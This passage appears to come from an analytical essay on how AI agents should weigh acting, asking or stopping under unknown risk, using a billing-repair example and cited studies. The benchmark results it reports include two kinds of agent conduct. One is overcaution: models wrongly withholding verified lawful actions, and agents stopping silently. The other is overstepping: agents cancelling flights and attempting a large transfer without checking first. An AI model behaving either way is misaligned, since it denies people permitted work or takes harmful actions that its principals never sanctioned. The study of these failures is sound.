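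The old program on the server shows a more practical weakness. The agent's description of the situation leaves out the one fact that matters, so the setting may look just like fifty others that engineers have changed safely. The agent then draws the wrong conclusion from those cases and doesn't ask. An engineer who had forgotten the program would make the same mistake if asked. Because the guarantee compares the agent with the engineer, this shared mistake wouldn't count as a shortfall.

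### Whose attitude to risk?

If no one can settle m, the agent still has to decide how much risk to accept on somebody else's behalf. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two models for this: a proxy agent, which copies its user's attitude to risk as a personal assistant might, and an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude to risk is set or tightly limited by its developer.

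Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that expected utility leaves out risk, which people care about. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected utility of 4.5, and so does one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001, but almost nobody sees these as equally good. A defender of expected utility can answer that the stakes are already in units of utility, so anyone who minds the second gamble more has measured their utilities wrongly. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that actual people are mostly averse to risk, and that an agent has to work for them.

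An agent that counted the unknown effect double on behalf of a cautious manager would repair only if its estimate of m were above −41 instead of −82. So the user's attitude can move the break-even point, but it isn't evidence about which side of that point m is on. The agent also needs to take care in finding out the user's attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices don't predict real ones, which is another reason to doubt surveys like Liu's.

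The proxy model seems wrong when the harm falls on others. If the billing repair could expose customers' records, the manager's taste for risk shouldn't determine how much danger the customers face. Clatterbuck and colleagues recognise that agents copying reckless users could threaten other people and leave nobody accountable, so a developer has good reason to limit how far a user can raise the risk.

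Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when someone should hand over a decision to an AI agent. Their answer depends on how closely the agent's values match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are and which actions it has available. Trusting an agent with any problem that might arise requires nearly perfect values and complete trust in its beliefs, but trusting it with one kind of problem can be rational even if its values differ noticeably from the person's. A company could reasonably let an agent restart servers on its own judgement and still require a person's approval to change settings that old programs read.

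### What developers have written

Companies that sell agents have to put some rule into practice now. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It relies mostly on the model's judgement, on the grounds that strict rules can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

Anthropic writes that being unhelpful is "never trivially 'safe'". It faults refusing a reasonable request because of possible but highly unlikely harms, and checking in more often than a simple task requires. But it doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if someone asks for them. If Claude sees a strong reason to depart from what its users want, it should choose the most cautious option, such as raising a concern or declining to continue. It should preferably do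 this before starting, as a surgeon with doubts about an operation should refuse it rather than stop halfway.

For the billing fault, this advice favours asking before attempting a repair if the unknown effect could be severe. It also covers timing, which the table of rules leaves out. Timing matters here because a half-finished repair may be worse than either a finished one or none. But the document offers no way to decide when a harm is too unlikely to count. Almost any change to a live system could conceivably do irreversible damage, so the model's choice depends heavily on how it interprets "could".

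In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a similar document, OpenAI (2025) asks models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, ask clarifying questions where appropriate, control side effects, and express uncertainty. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects.

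Asking about the company's intentions wouldn't help much with the billing fault, because the company clearly wants the fault gone and its records intact. It lacks a fact about its own system, so the agent needs to ask someone who knows that system, who may not be the person who assigned the job. The Spec's instruction to control side effects is more relevant, but an agent can't easily control an effect it can't describe.

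Written instructions also don't show how a model will behave. OpenAI's published tests of how well its models follow the Spec covered only the parts about text conversations, and the company planned to cover agents later.

### Do agents stop in time?

Two sets of tests from the summer of 2026 seem to give opposite answers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Liu of the fear-of-the-unknown model) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should act in one version of each task and should refuse or ask for clarification in the other, which differs by a single detail. An agent that always acted or always refused would get every pair wrong.

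The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly 80.6% of the time but held back correctly only 59.1% of the time. They were no better at holding back when the task would change something than when it only required a report. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to send a $5 million bank transfer and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

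In the tasks where the warning sign appeared partway through, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output, so missing information was often not the cause. A better rule for valuing m wouldn't help in these cases, because the agent never gets as far as applying it.

Serdar and Mertayak (2026), in *SteerBench-Work*, found the reverse. They built 106 scenarios, many from real incidents, each with a proposed action and all the relevant evidence. The models' only task was to classify the action as one that should go ahead or one that should wait for a person. Across 30 model set-ups, the models wrongly held back 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those that should have waited.

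In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 set-ups correctly withheld the notices. In the matching scenario, the agent has a single notice to send, and three separate checks have confirmed that it is lawful, accurate and fair. Twenty-four of the 30 set-ups still withheld it. The models seem to have reacted to the resemblance to a famous scandal and given too little weight to the checks.

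The size of this excess caution depends on who labels the right answers. When the majority vote of three independent raters replaced the benchmark's own labels, wrongful holds rose to 41.1% and wrongful approvals fell to 0.36%. Serdar and Mertayak work for the company AgentDock, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on their labels alone.

The two studies' results probably differ because in SteerBench-Work someone had already identified the decision and put it to the model, while in AgentAbstain the agent had to notice it while busy with a task. If this is right, models can be too cautious when asked about a risk and too careless when nobody asks. A separate check before each important action would then catch more risks than a general instruction to be careful, although the checking model would also need better evidence or training to avoid blocking harmless work. Both studies used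 models from before autumn 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Some checks don't need a model or a person. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that examines a command before it runs. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands across 482 software tools and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The simplest parts, which check the command's syntax and whether the program it calls exists, caught half of all the errors with no false alarms. But a valid command can still do harm, and an instruction to change the server setting would pass this check because the instruction itself is valid.

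### What caution costs

In the repair case, a needless stop loses 8.2, while a repair that should have waited loses an average of 0.1L − 8.2. If equal numbers of jobs are safe and unsafe, and an agent makes errors at the rates in SteerBench-Work, the two kinds of error lose the same amount in total when L is about 2,400. When L is smaller, needless stops lose more in total, even though each one looks harmless.

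The losses from asking questions also add up over many jobs. The next table gives the expected loss over a thousand repair jobs, assuming that the unknown effect, if it occurred, would be worth −1,000 in some jobs and be harmless in the rest.

| Policy | Effect harmful in 5% of jobs | Effect harmful in 1% of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Always repair | 6,800 | 2,800 |
| Always ask, for a fee of 3 | 5,210 | 4,882 |

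Asking every time is the best policy in the first column but costs about 2,100 more than repairing every time in the second. The best policy changes when about 3.3% of jobs are harmful. A minimax-regret agent would ask in both columns, because 3 is less than 8.2 and the rule ignores how often the bad case occurs. The rule is therefore more useful for an unfamiliar kind of job than for one the agent has done many times.

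An agent that records the answers can move from one policy to the other. After a few hundred questions, it has a fair idea of how often the effect is harmful, without having caused any harm. It could then use an ordinary estimate of expected utility for that kind of job and ask only about new kinds. The agents in both papers by Plaut and colleagues also ask less as they learn, but they judge each situation by its resemblance to earlier ones, without estimating how often harm occurs.

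Asking too many questions can also make the answers less reliable. Someone who has approved two hundred harmless repairs may approve the next one without reading it. Serdar and Mertayak report that Anthropic uses an automatic classifier in its coding agent partly to reduce this kind of fatigue. If fatigue raises the engineer's error rate from 5% to 20%, the largest L for which free advice is worth following drops from about 1,720 to about 490.

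An agent can also stop without clearly saying so. In AgentAbstain, nearly 18% of the runs in which the agent should have held back ended with no harmful action but also no clear refusal or question. If this happened in the billing case, the fault would remain and nobody would know about it, so the company would lose more than the 10 it expected to lose by stopping.

Waiting can also do damage that nobody can estimate. Suppose that stopping, on top of its loss of 10, has a 10% chance of an unknown effect that, like the repair's, ranges from −L to 0. The largest shortfall from stopping is now 8.2 + 0.1L, which happens when waiting does the most harm and the repair would have done none. The largest shortfall from repairing is still 0.1L − 8.2. Repairing is therefore better for every L under both minimax regret and maximin. An agent that treats stopping as safe by definition would miss this,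 and so would one that waits for an engineer's answer while the damage grows.
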